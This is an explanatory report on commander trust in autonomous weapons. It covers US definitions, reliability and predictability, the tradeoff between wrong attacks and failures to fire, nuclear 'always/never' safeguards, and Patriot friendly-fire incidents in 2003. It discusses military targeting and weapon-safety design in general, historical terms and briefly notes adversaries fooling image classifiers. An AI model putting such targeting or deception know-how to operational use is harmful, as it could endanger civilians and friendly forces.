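# Commander trust and predictability in autonomous weapons: failure to fire and unintended engagement

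## What autonomous weapons are and the two ways they can fail a commander

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can select and attack targets without further human action. Weapons have had part of this ability since at least May 1943, when the Allies first used the Mk-24 "Fido", an air-dropped torpedo that located German submarines by sound and steered itself towards them. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, begins the American history of such weapons with Fido in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a set of proposals published by the Washington think tank CNAS. Engineers have since built air defences, munitions that circle over an area and, lately, drones that automate more of the work of finding and attacking a target.

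A commander who orders the use of such a weapon gives up some of the last decisions before an attack and relies on the weapon to act as intended. It may attack something nobody intended, or fail to attack when it should. How far officers can trust autonomous weapons depends on both failures.

### From detection to attack

An engagement, which soldiers also call a kill chain, is the sequence of steps from detecting a target to attacking it. When people do every step, a radar operator typically notices a contact and tracks its course and speed, someone identifies it, an officer decides to attack it and not others, a crew chooses when to fire, and a gunner aims or steers the round. Designers can automate any of these steps separately, so two weapons that both "fire by themselves" may differ a good deal in what they leave to people.

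A homing missile automates the last step of an attack. The pilot who fires a heat-seeking missile has already found the enemy aircraft, identified it and chosen to attack it. After launch, the missile only has to follow that aircraft.

Once its crew switches it to automatic mode, the Phalanx, a radar-directed gun on American warships, searches the sky, tracks incoming objects, computes from their speed and course whether they threaten the ship, and fires at those that do. The crew watches and can stop it. The Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have a similar mode, which according to CNAS exists for large raids that would overwhelm human operators. In these engagements, people decide only whether to switch the mode on and, continually after that, whether to leave it on.

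Loitering munitions fly to an area, search it and dive on the targets they find. In many models an operator picks the target from a video feed, but an autonomous model selects it without an operator. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US military developed and tested an autonomous model, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), to hunt missile launchers that fired and then hid. It could fly out 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy anything whose signature matched its library of approved targets. People chose the area and the library, and the weapon detected, identified, selected and attacked the targets.

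An autonomous drone can take the same steps. Work also expects AI-enabled weapons to share target information and coordinate their strikes after launch, in which case the weapons, rather than a human, would also decide which of them strikes which target.

### Semi-autonomous, supervised and autonomous operation

Most discussions of these differences start from American wording. The current version is in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, which also lays down how the Pentagon tests and approves such weapons. It has three definitions:

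- A **semi-autonomous** weapon is one meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.
- An **autonomous** weapon, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An **operator-supervised autonomous** weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

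The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these categories to the popular phrases human "in the loop" (semi-autonomous), "on the loop" (supervised) and "out of the loop" (fully autonomous). In the directive, supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous ones, not a separate category as the phrases suggest. The Phalanx in automatic mode is autonomous because it selects its own targets, even with a crew watching. The classification depends on whether the weapon or an operator selects the target, not on how sophisticated the software is, so a crude weapon can be autonomous and an advanced one semi-autonomous.

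The hard part is deciding what counts as a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts, but a model of tank does not, because it is a type of target and could turn up anywhere. The Pentagon can therefore class the CBU-105 bomb as semi-autonomous, because a person chooses the group of vehicles over which it releases its 40 submunitions, even though each submunition then finds its own vehicle. LOCAAS counts as autonomous because it is programmed to destroy any matching launcher in its search area.

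Target movement can blur that line during a single flight. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is doubtful whether they are still attacking the group that a person selected. The directive does not settle this question. An update may do so, since President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive and ordered a yearly review after that in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June.

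Other governments have borrowed the American terms but have not settled on them. Austin Wyatt, in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* (2020), traces the most common definition of a lethal autonomous weapon to the directive's first edition, published in 2012. That edition used the term "human operator", and the 2023 edition removed the word "human". *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* argues that this changes the definition, but the objection looks weak because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as "a person". Six states, including Japan and the United Kingdom, used the new wording in draft articles for the UN talks in March 2023.

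However, there is no agreed international definition, and the matter will stay open for some time. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which these talks take place, gave a group of experts two years to draft an international instrument. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), they put off deciding whether it will be legally binding. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for defining the software that fuses sensor data and picks targets as a weapon system in its own right, regardless of which drone or missile carries out the strike.

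### Predictable and reliable

Reliability is how often a weapon does what it was designed to do in stated conditions. The White House memorandum defines it in much the same way, as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Predictability is how well a trained user can foresee what the weapon will do in given conditions. The memorandum also defines robustness, controllability and steerability, but not predictability. The closest official requirement, in Directive 3000.09, is that weapons "function as anticipated" in realistic operational environments.

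A weapon can be predictable even where it is unreliable. Suppose a missile with a camera in its nose always loses its target in fog. Its reliability in fog is zero, but it is entirely predictable, so a commander who knows this can keep it for clear days and plan something else for the rest. Suppose a second missile hits 80 times in 100 in any weather, but nobody can tell beforehand which shots will miss. In fog it is far more reliable than the first missile, but it is harder to plan around if the commander has only one shot. Planning is easier with 100 shots, because if the misses are independent of one another, the number of hits will fall between 72 and 88 about 19 times in 20. The misses may not be independent in weapons that run on software, because identical copies can make the same error on the same scene and all miss together.

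Predictability also depends on the user. A trained crew may foresee behaviour that surprises a new crew using the same weapon. The Department of Defense therefore wants training that teaches operators and commanders "the functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of a system's autonomy.

The commander must predict both how the weapon will behave and what effect it will have in a battle that keeps changing. This was easy with CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979, because anyone who understood the mine could foresee more or less what it would hit. (The directive excludes mines, so officially CAPTOR is not an autonomous weapon, though it selected its own targets.) It was anchored to the ocean floor, ignored surface ships, and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. The CNAS paper explains that the risk of an unintended attack was extremely low because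 there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were.

If the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the early 1980s found no ship at the expected spot, it searched the area that the target could have reached since launch. A ship making 30 knots can be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of its old position after half an hour, which is a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour the circle is four times as large. The missile's search rule is the same, but the larger circle is more likely to contain someone else's ship. The Pentagon's leaders had the same worry about LOCAAS, because the risk of a wrong attack rose with the size of the search area and the length of the mission, however well the weapon recognised launchers.

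### Unintended engagement and failure to engage

An unintended engagement is an attack on people or things that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. The Department of Defense also counts unacceptable collateral damage as an unintended engagement. Because the definition depends on human intention, a weapon can cause one without malfunctioning.

A failure to engage is the opposite case, in which the weapon does not attack a target that it was meant to attack, whatever the cause. The directive has no entry for this. Its entry for "failure" covers any actual or perceived loss of intended function. But when the same entry explains what minimising failure means, it mentions only unintended engagements, which designers must reduce to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives". A further clause rules out achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. The official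 text therefore covers missed attacks indirectly, as objectives that the force did not meet.

Most causes can produce either failure, as these invented cases illustrate.

| Cause | Unintended engagement | Failure to engage |
|---|---|---|
| Broken part | A short circuit launches a missile | A dead battery leaves the seeker without power |
| Wrong identification | The software classes a bus as a missile launcher | The software classes a launcher as a bus |
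| Lost link | The operator sees a mistake but cannot transmit the order to stop | The weapon needs an approval that never arrives |
| Enemy deception | A false signal draws the weapon onto a civilian ship | A decoy draws the weapon away from the real target |
| Human misuse | The crew enters the wrong search area | The crew leaves the weapon in standby |
| Limit built in on purpose | None, since the limit only withholds fire | The target is outside the authorised area, and the weapon does not fire |

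People also misidentify targets. According to an analysis of operations in Afghanistan cited by CNAS, misidentification led to about half of all civilian casualties caused by US forces, and human operators made most of those errors. An autonomous weapon that sometimes misidentifies its target therefore has to be compared with human crews who make the same mistake.

Only the last row of the table describes a refusal, which is a failure to engage caused by a limit built or trained into the system rather than by a fault. The term does not imply that the weapon has a will. A refusal can come from a line of code that forbids firing outside a set area, or from training that leads an AI model to turn down certain requests.

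Mixed cases are common, but most can be classified by asking whether the weapon would still have held its fire if every part had worked, the link had been up and the identification had been correct. Suppose a drone has instructions to fly home when it loses contact. If jamming cuts the link and the drone turns back, the cause is enemy action, because the drone would have attacked with a working link. If the same drone reaches the edge of its authorised area and lets a correctly identified tank drive away, that is a refusal.

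Official policy requires a weapon not to fire in some cases. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. An officer watching a screen may be unable to tell such a stop from a breakdown unless the weapon reports which has happened.

### Who answers for the weapon

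A machine cannot be held responsible for an error, so responsibility stays with people, primarily the commander who ordered the weapon's use. The Department of Defense requires everyone who authorises, directs or carries out the use of these weapons to act with appropriate care and to obey the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are orders on when, where and against whom force may be used. Under the department's AI principles, its personnel also remain responsible for the technology's development and deployment, so a commander's duty does not excuse a careless designer or tester.

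The CNAS principles, which are proposals and not official policy, go further. In them, Work writes that human responsibility cannot pass to machines "under any circumstances", and that where the outcome of a step is uncertain, people must take responsibility for the uncertainty as well. A commander who knowingly launches a weapon with a wide range of possible outcomes would then be responsible for whichever one occurs. This is bearable because Work also requires whoever authorises the attack to have enough information about the weapon's expected performance, the target and the surroundings, including any civilians there.

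The difficulty comes when that information was accurate at launch but is out of date by the time of the attack. In the case of the scattered tanks, Tan finds it unclear whether or how command responsibility would apply to the officer who approved the original target if the swarm then violated the law of war. Under Work's principles, the officer is responsible at least for the decision to launch. Whether the officer is also to blame for what followed would depend largely on how much of the swarm's and the tanks' behaviour anyone could have foreseen.

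## Why commanders want predictable weapons, and why preventing one failure invites the other

Officers who are responsible for a weapon after launch can keep it to their plan by predicting what it will do and using it only where that behaviour is acceptable, or by intervening when it goes wrong. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a CNAS study, Scharre (2016) treats effective control as the combination of these two abilities. He sets aside law and ethics, assumes that the weapon works properly in most conditions, and examines what happens in the others. He defines failure as any behaviour that departs from what the user intended.

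### Foreseeing and correcting

On 17 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, the crew of an American F-15E launched a guided weapon at coordinates where planners expected to find a Serbian radar. An officer on the aircraft steered it using the picture from a sensor in the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared enough to show what looked like a church steeple. The planners had been wrong about the target, but the officer could still steer the weapon and, with three seconds left, turned it into an empty field.

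The user of an autonomous weapon that is out of radio contact has no such last chance, and must rely entirely on predicting what it will do. For Scharre, this means knowing the weapon's limits and the conditions in which it will fail, as well as how it behaves when it works properly. A commander needs that knowledge to avoid using the weapon where it would fail.

Simple weapons behave the most predictably, but they work in few places. A weapon that has to tell tanks from buses in a town needs far more software than a mine that detects submarines, and more software leaves more room for behaviour nobody has seen yet. Scharre gives an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, though rigorous testing has cut the rate to between 0.1 and 0.5 in some cases. Even at the lowest rate, the 20 million lines in the F-35 fighter would contain about 2,000 errors. Most of them presumably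 never matter in combat, but nobody can say in advance which ones will.

He also rejects the common description of complex autonomous systems as unpredictable. Such a system may behave just as its users expect in nearly all conditions, but they cannot say with confidence where those conditions end. For a commander this is worse than a known defect, such as a missile's inability to see through fog, because a commander cannot plan around a flaw that nobody has found.

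### How much damage a weapon does before someone stops it

Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm that a failing system could do before a person corrects it. One ingredient is the system's inherent hazard, which depends on the task and the surroundings: 2,000-pound bombs are more hazardous than a taser, and a weapon that hunts people endangers civilians more than one that hunts only tanks. The other main ingredient is the time between the start of the failure and the correction. He gives no formula, but for a weapon that attacks at a steady rate, multiplication is a fair approximation:

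damage potential = harm per attack × attacks per minute × minutes until correction

A weapon with the same flawed sensor and software can make one wrong attack or 30, depending on how it is supervised and how many missiles it carries. Suppose it attacks once every 10 seconds. If its crew needs one minute to notice that it is attacking the wrong things and switch it off, it makes six wrong attacks. If the crew needs five minutes, it makes 30, or eight if it carries only eight missiles. If an operator has to approve every attack and spots the mistake after the first, it makes one.

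The minutes include a person's reaction time, any delay before a signal arrives, and the time the crew needs to realise that something is wrong, understand it and find the right remedy. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators had about 2,000 alarms in their control room and reacted within seconds, yet they took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a crucial valve was stuck open. Supervision can therefore provide less control than it appears to. Scharre compares it to giving an inattentive passenger in a self-driving car a steering wheel at motorway speed, which provides only "the illusion of control".

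He illustrates the idea with weapons that attack radars. He supposes that they all use the same seeker, which mistakes some friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The HARM, a missile that a pilot fires at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes and detects little of its surroundings, so it has few chances to find a wrong target. The Harpy, a loitering munition, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, at least 33 times as long. Like the HARM, it can destroy only one object, but its operators may be unable to recall it. A hypothetical drone that carries several missiles and asks a controller to approve each strike could make one mistake before the controller halts it. Without the controller, the same drone could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles, and it might roam for 8 to 24 hours.

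The comparison isolates what autonomy adds, because nothing else about the seeker changes. It does not show that the autonomous weapon does more harm overall, since a weapon that fails rarely but badly can do less total damage than one that fails often but mildly. Scharre grants that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control, but his claim is about how bad a failure can become once it starts.

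### One error across a whole force

A flaw in one weapon's software is almost certainly in every other weapon that runs the same software. Suppose that a force has 100 autonomous weapons, and that each has a 1 in 100 chance of attacking wrongly when it sees a column of farm vehicles at dusk. If the errors were independent, an evening when all 100 weapons saw such a column would bring one wrong attack on average, and six or more only about once in 2,000 such evenings. But if the weapons are identical and all see much the same scene, none attacks on 99 evenings out of 100, and all 100 attack on the remaining one. The average is still one wrong attack per evening, so an officer who knew only the average could not tell a tolerable weapon from a disastrous one.

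Aircraft have failed together in this way. Scharre recounts that eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the international date line. The date line was well known, but testing had not shown how the software would respond to it.

Human error is more varied. Thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in exactly the same way, and Scharre regards this variety as a natural protection against mass failure. The protection is only partial, because soldiers share training, orders and intelligence reports, and one bad report can mislead a whole brigade. But soldiers who see others firing at a school bus may stop and ask why, whereas if one copy of a program misidentifies the bus as a target, the other copies will too.

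Repeated errors also weaken the usual safeguard against a miss, which is to fire more than one missile. If a missile hits 80 times in 100 and its misses are independent, firing two raises the chance of at least one hit to 96 in 100. But if both missiles carry software that cannot recognise a launcher under a new kind of camouflage net, the second does not improve the chance of hitting it. A commander can reduce the risk of such shared failures by mixing types of weapon or versions of software, though this makes training and supply harder.

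### What each failure does to a plan

A brigade might have to cross a river at dawn, with autonomous air-defence guns covering the bridge and loitering munitions searching the far bank for the enemy's rocket launchers.

If a gun shoots down one of the brigade's own helicopters, the brigade loses the crew and may also lose the rest of its air support, because other pilots will keep away from the bridge until someone convinces them that the guns are safe. The commander can switch the guns off to bring the pilots back, but that leaves the bridge open to attack. A weapon that stops responding to commands can keep friendly forces away even if it hits nobody. Scharre likens such a weapon to a "mad guard dog", and the result to an accidental minefield that may cover a very wide area.

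A gun that fails to fire leaves a gap in the defense, because the plan counted on the gun. The brigade may not learn of the gap until an enemy drone has flown through it. A commander who knew that this type of gun misses small drones could have posted a few soldiers with machine guns on the bank. The damage comes from both the failure and the surprise, so better prediction can reduce it even when the gun still fails.

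If a munition passes over a launcher on the far bank without attacking, the chance may not return. The launcher was in the open for ten minutes and will fire from somewhere else next time. This failure is easy to overlook afterwards because an attack that never happened leaves no wreckage.

An unintended attack can also change the course of a war, or start one. A Harpy cannot return, so launching one is already a decision to use force. But a reusable drone can patrol a border before any fighting has begun, and if it is fully autonomous, its owners have handed over part of the decision to start hostilities. In a crisis, it might correctly identify and destroy an enemy radar that would be a legitimate target in wartime, while its own government was trying to avoid a war. Scharre counts this as a failure because no commander intended the attack.

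### Predictable to the user and not to the enemy

Predictability has a serious drawback, because an enemy who knows that a weapon always attacks the strongest radar signal can draw its fire with a cheap transmitter in a field. Scharre himself warns of this "behavioral hacking", in which an adversary exploits a system's predictable behavior to trick it. Armies also buy autonomy for its flexibility, and if a commander could foresee everything a weapon would do, a list of instructions could replace the autonomy.

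Rigid rules can also cause problems for a system's owner when other people do not behave as the rules assume. CNA (2018), a research centre that analyses operations for the US military and is separate from CNAS, cites an early study in which self-driving cars were five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in a crash, though they were never at fault. The self-driving cars followed the rules of the road but did not account for bad human driving.

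A weapon can be predictable enough for its commander without being predictable to the enemy, because the commander does not need to forecast every move. A passenger in a self-driving taxi cannot say when it will brake, but can expect it to arrive without hitting anyone. Likewise, a drone might choose its route at random within an agreed area, attack only vehicles of an agreed kind and leave at an agreed time. Neither the enemy nor the commander would know where it would be at noon, but the commander could still tell the neighbouring battalion which valley to stay out of.

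This answers the point about flexibility better than the point about deception. A weapon can vary its route at random, but it recognises tanks the same way on every flight. That method will become harder to keep secret in a long war, because an enemy who captures one of the weapons can test decoys on it until one works.

However, a weapon that its owner finds hard to understand is no safer from deception. Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune showed in 2015 that image-recognition networks that generally performed well could also label patterns of static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. Scharre cites the result because no human would make such a mistake, so a user would be unlikely to think to guard against it. An enemy with time to experiment might find such a pattern before the owner does, and could then predict the weapon's behaviour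 when its own commander could not.

### Moving the threshold

Commanders and designers can reduce wrong attacks by making a weapon more cautious, but it will then fail to fire at more of the targets it should attack. The following invented numbers illustrate this tradeoff.

Suppose an air-defence weapon detects 1,000 objects, or contacts, of which 50 are hostile and 950 are friendly or neutral. The weapon scores each contact on how hostile it looks. Hostile contacts score higher on average, but scores vary within each group because a damaged airliner may fly like a bomber and a careful bomber may fly like an airliner. The two groups' scores form bell curves of equal width that overlap in the middle. Their averages are three standard deviations apart, where a standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores are spread. The weapon attacks every contact that scores above a set level,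 called its decision threshold.

| Threshold (standard deviations above the friendly or neutral average) | Wrong attacks, out of 950 | Hostile contacts missed, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 151 | 1 |
| 1.5 (midway between the averages) | 63 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 22 | 8 |
| 2.5 | 6 | 15 |
| 3.0 (the hostile average) | 1 | 25 |

At the midway threshold, the weapon classifies about 93 in 100 contacts correctly, but more than half of its 110 attacks are wrong. Friendly and neutral contacts outnumber hostile ones 19 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many wrong attacks. Raising the threshold to the hostile average nearly eliminates these, but the weapon then fails to attack half of the hostile contacts.

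The best row of the table depends on how bad each error is. The midway threshold does the least total harm only if missing one hostile contact is 19 times as bad as making one wrong attack. A captain whose ship a single missile could sink might accept that ratio. If the two errors are equally bad, the best threshold is close to 2.5. If a wrong attack is ten times as bad as a miss, the best threshold is about 3.25. The weapon would then, by design, let roughly 30 of the 50 hostile contacts pass, and it would look broken to the gunner watching.

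The result also depends on traffic. If the number of friendly and neutral contacts doubles because an air corridor has reopened, mistaken attacks double too, even though the weapon has not changed. A commander therefore cannot predict what a threshold will do from the weapon's specification alone.

Moving the threshold reduces one failure but increases the other. Reducing both requires a better sensor or more information. If a better sensor separated the averages by four standard deviations instead of three, the midway threshold would give about 22 wrong attacks and one miss, down from 63 and three. Adding a second sensor as good as the original would do slightly better, with about 16 wrong attacks and one miss, if the sensors' errors were independent and the weapon combined their scores well.

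The results depend on how the weapon combines the two sensors. If it attacks only when both separately exceed their midway thresholds, wrong attacks fall to about four, but misses rise from three to six. If either sensor is enough, misses fall almost to zero and wrong attacks rise to about 123. Advice to add another check is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the weapon does when the checks disagree.

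Information can also come from other sources, such as flight plans or identification friend or foe (IFF), equipment that queries an aircraft and recognises a friendly reply. IFF can perform poorly, which contributed to an American Patriot battery shooting down a British aircraft in 2003. Waiting for a second look adds information too, but a fast missile may arrive before then.

### Always and never

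Nuclear planners have struggled with a similar demand for more than 70 years. A nuclear weapon must always work when the legitimate authority orders its use, and never work otherwise. *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* (Feaver, 2017), testimony to a US Senate committee, explains why neither requirement can be relaxed. If an enemy believes that a clever first strike would leave the American arsenal unusable, it has a strong reason to strike early in a crisis. And a single accidental detonation could start an escalation that threatens civilisation.

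Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, credit Feaver with the name "always/never" for this problem. His central point is that measures that strengthen one side of it can weaken the other. If a government authorises officers in the field to fire without further orders, an enemy cannot disarm it by killing its leaders, but a confused officer might fire by mistake. The most extreme measure is what Lewis and Tertrais describe as a "dead hand", a system that would ensure a launch even after the political leaders had died.

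Codes and two-person rules guard against unauthorized use, but they can also prevent authorized use. Authentication codes prove that whoever gives the order is entitled to give it, and enabling codes unlock a missile or warhead. The locks on warheads, known as permissive action links, make a stolen weapon useless. Many countries also use some form of two-person rule, so that no individual can complete certain steps alone. Each measure adds a requirement that must be met at the right moment, and a working weapon stays locked if the code does not arrive. Feaver distinguishes a system that fails safe from one that fails "impotent", and warns that design features that make impotence more likely could undermine deterrence.

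Tight control can also defeat itself. When senior commanders impose restrictions that keep subordinates from doing their jobs, the subordinates have a reason to invent workarounds that their superiors may not know about or fully understand. Feaver calls this the "paradox of control". The system is then safe on paper, but senior commanders cannot foresee how it will behave in practice.

Human judgement provides part of the protection against a mistaken launch. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real first strike would involve many more, and reported a malfunction. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre remarks that an autonomous system in his place would have done whatever it was programmed to do. But in a real attack the same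 judgement would have delayed the response, so it helped prevent a mistaken launch ("never") at some risk of failing to launch when needed ("always").

The Pentagon eventually attached numbers to "never". Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, traces the numerical standards to a letter of 14 March 1968 from Carl Walske, a Defense Department official. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its 2020 nuclear handbook, lists the criteria that all American warheads must meet:

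- In normal conditions, before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime.
- In an accident such as a fire or an aircraft crash, before the enabling signals, the chance must not exceed one in a million per accident.
- If the warhead's conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above that of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

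For a stockpile of 5,000 warheads that each just met the one-in-a-billion standard, the chance of even one premature detonation in normal conditions would be about one in 200,000 over their lifetimes. Engineers cannot demonstrate such rates by trial, so they argue from the design. (The same difficulty affects autonomous weapons.)

Modern American warheads keep the parts needed for detonation behind a barrier that blocks stray electricity. Two independent switches called stronglinks control whether current can pass through it. One activates only after a person enters a complex pattern of pulses, which the weapon cannot store. The other activates on a different pattern, which the weapon supplies once its sensors detect the expected flight path. A severe fire would eventually melt the barrier, so designers add weaklinks, parts that are essential to detonation and fail before the barrier does.

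A weaklink is designed to turn a warhead into a dud. The Department of Defense accepts this because it sets separate requirements for safety and reliability. A warhead must be highly reliable in ordinary service and wartime use. It must be safe in those conditions and in accidents, so a burnt warhead has to remain harmless but does not have to work.

A safety device made many W47s, the warheads of the submarine-launched Polaris missile, unreliable. When the United States suspended nuclear testing in 1958, designers at the Livermore laboratory had not yet made the W47 safe against an explosion at a single point. They could not hold the tests they needed to develop a safer design, so they added a mechanical device that had to complete a movement before the warhead could work. Corrosion later kept the device from fully arming in a large number of the warheads that inspectors sampled. A large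 fraction of the W47s would have been duds, and the number was growing as the warheads aged. The laboratory solved the problem by replacing the primary, the fission stage that sets off the rest of the warhead, with one that was safe without the device.

The choice was reasonable, since other weapons used mechanical safety devices successfully and the designers had every confidence in this one. But every intended detonation then depended on a part added to prevent a rare accidental one, and the part aged. Miller (2025), a former director of Livermore, judges in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* that many known stockpile problems date from the early development of modern warheads and are extremely unlikely today. The W47 is so poor a guide to current warheads for that reason, but it is still a clear case of a device that protected against accidental detonation and caused failure to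 detonate when intended.

Doubts about safety can leave a force without usable weapons even when every lock works. Around the same time, scientists who re-examined test data found that the B28 bomb might not be safe in an accident. Production and delivery slowed drastically, and the US Strategic Air Command suspended missions in Europe during high international tension.

### Two locks in an ordinary shell

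A conventional artillery shell has to meet a smaller version of the same demand. It must survive years of handling without exploding, then explode after a crew fires it. Its fuze, the device that sets off the explosive, typically keeps a sensitive detonator out of line with the main charge until two locks have released. When the gun fires, the acceleration drives back a spring-loaded weight, which releases one lock. The grooves in the barrel spin the shell, and the spin throws the other lock outwards.

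A shell's two locks have to respond to different physical effects, so that no single accident opens both. A fall off a lorry jolts the shell but doesn't spin it fast, and rolling down a slope turns it without the jolt of firing.

Some invented figures show why this works so well. Suppose each lock opens wrongly in one accident out of 1,000 and sticks in one firing out of 1,000, and the locks are independent. Both then open wrongly in one accident out of a million, and about two shells in 1,000 are duds, instead of the one in 1,000 with a single lock. The second lock makes accidental arming 1,000 times rarer and only doubles the number of duds. But if the locks are not independent, because one manufacturing fault can open both, the chance of accidental arming may be much closer to one in 1,000 than to one in a million.

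Selecting the right target is usually harder than detecting that a shell has been fired. Being fired from a gun is unlike anything that happens to a shell in storage, so a fuze can distinguish the two almost perfectly. A hostile aircraft and a friendly one may differ far less on radar, so their scores overlap. A fuze also detects only that the shell was fired, not whether the crew aimed at the right target.

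Weapon designers can still borrow the principle by requiring evidence from sources that fail for different reasons. Scharre describes an American system called C-RAM, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds heading for a base. Its software tracks friendly aircraft and creates a no-fire sector around each one. A human operator then verifies that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way before pressing a button to authorise the attack. A person can easily lose track of an aircraft, and software can easily misread a situation its programmers never imagined, so each check can catch errors that the other misses. But either check can also stop the gun from firing at a real threat, so a rocket that crosses a protected sector, or arrives while the operator hesitates, may reach the base.

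### How often either failure happens

These arguments explain why both failures occur and why preventing one invites the other, but they cannot show how often either happens. The 50 hostile contacts, the bell curves and the one-in-1,000 locks are assumptions, and different ones would change the size of the trade-off but not its direction. Scharre also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that accidents are inevitable, given enough time, in complex systems where one fault sets off the next before anyone can react. Such accidents can still be rare, and Scharre notes that designers often cannot estimate their rate in advance.

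Even long experience with a weapon may not show how reliable it is. According to Miller, nuclear weapons have never been tested in a "statistically meaningful way", and confidence in them rests on calculation, partial tests and expert judgement. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, Hayes (2026) argues that the US military's methods for estimating the reliability of its nuclear weapons and command procedures may give commanders false confidence.

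CNA criticises the UN talks on autonomous weapons for treating risk largely in theory, and recommends that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons make unintended attacks. Humans have a poor record here, since fratricide caused 17 per cent of American casualties in the major combat operations of 2003 in Iraq. But counting only unintended attacks would favour a weapon that hardly ever fires. A fair comparison also needs the number of targets each weapon should have attacked but did not, and the number of hostile, friendly and neutral contacts it encountered.

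## Weapons that fired at the wrong target or without an order

Two American air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft in combat, and official inquiries have published enough about both to separate the equipment's errors from the crews'. The Army's Patriot destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which uses the Aegis combat system, fired at two Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea and hit one. People took part in all of these engagements, but the officer who set off one of the launches may not have meant to order it.

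### Patriot's automatic mode

When a Patriot battery's radar detects an object, its computers classify it as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The operators see the classification as a symbol on a screen. In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

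According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because it would fire only in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. He took part in early studies that suggested the automatic mode was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use that mode.

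This practice changed in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for operators to work through each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army was very pleased with Patriot after the war, and then reduced its crews' experience and training. In 1992 Hawley wrote an unpublished paper warning of trouble. He recalls that a specialist on the Army's later investigation told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. Hawley has a stake in this claim, but other inquiries support much of his account.

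By 2003 Patriot was used mainly to defend against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, reported that Patriot batteries in Iraq had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. Both shootdowns began when a crew either mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile or reacted to a missile that did not exist.

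### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq began its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the aircraft displayed as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. The crew queried the contact with IFF and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired, killing the pilot and navigator. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry.

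The first error was that the computer classified a Tornado descending towards its base as an anti-radiation missile. Patriot recognises hostile missiles partly by their flight path, and the Tornado fitted its stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which were very broad because they covered types from all over the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the threat known to exist in Iraq. The software applied its rules correctly, so the people who chose such broad criteria, well before the war, made the mistake.

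IFF should have caught the error. Coalition aircraft used two IFF codes, an unencrypted one called Mode 1 and an encrypted one called Mode 4. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. A Mode 4 reply from the Tornado would have prevented the engagement, but the aircraft did not answer, most probably because a power supply had failed. Such a failure might not show up in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the aircraft's IFF equipment before the engines started and found it working, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission.

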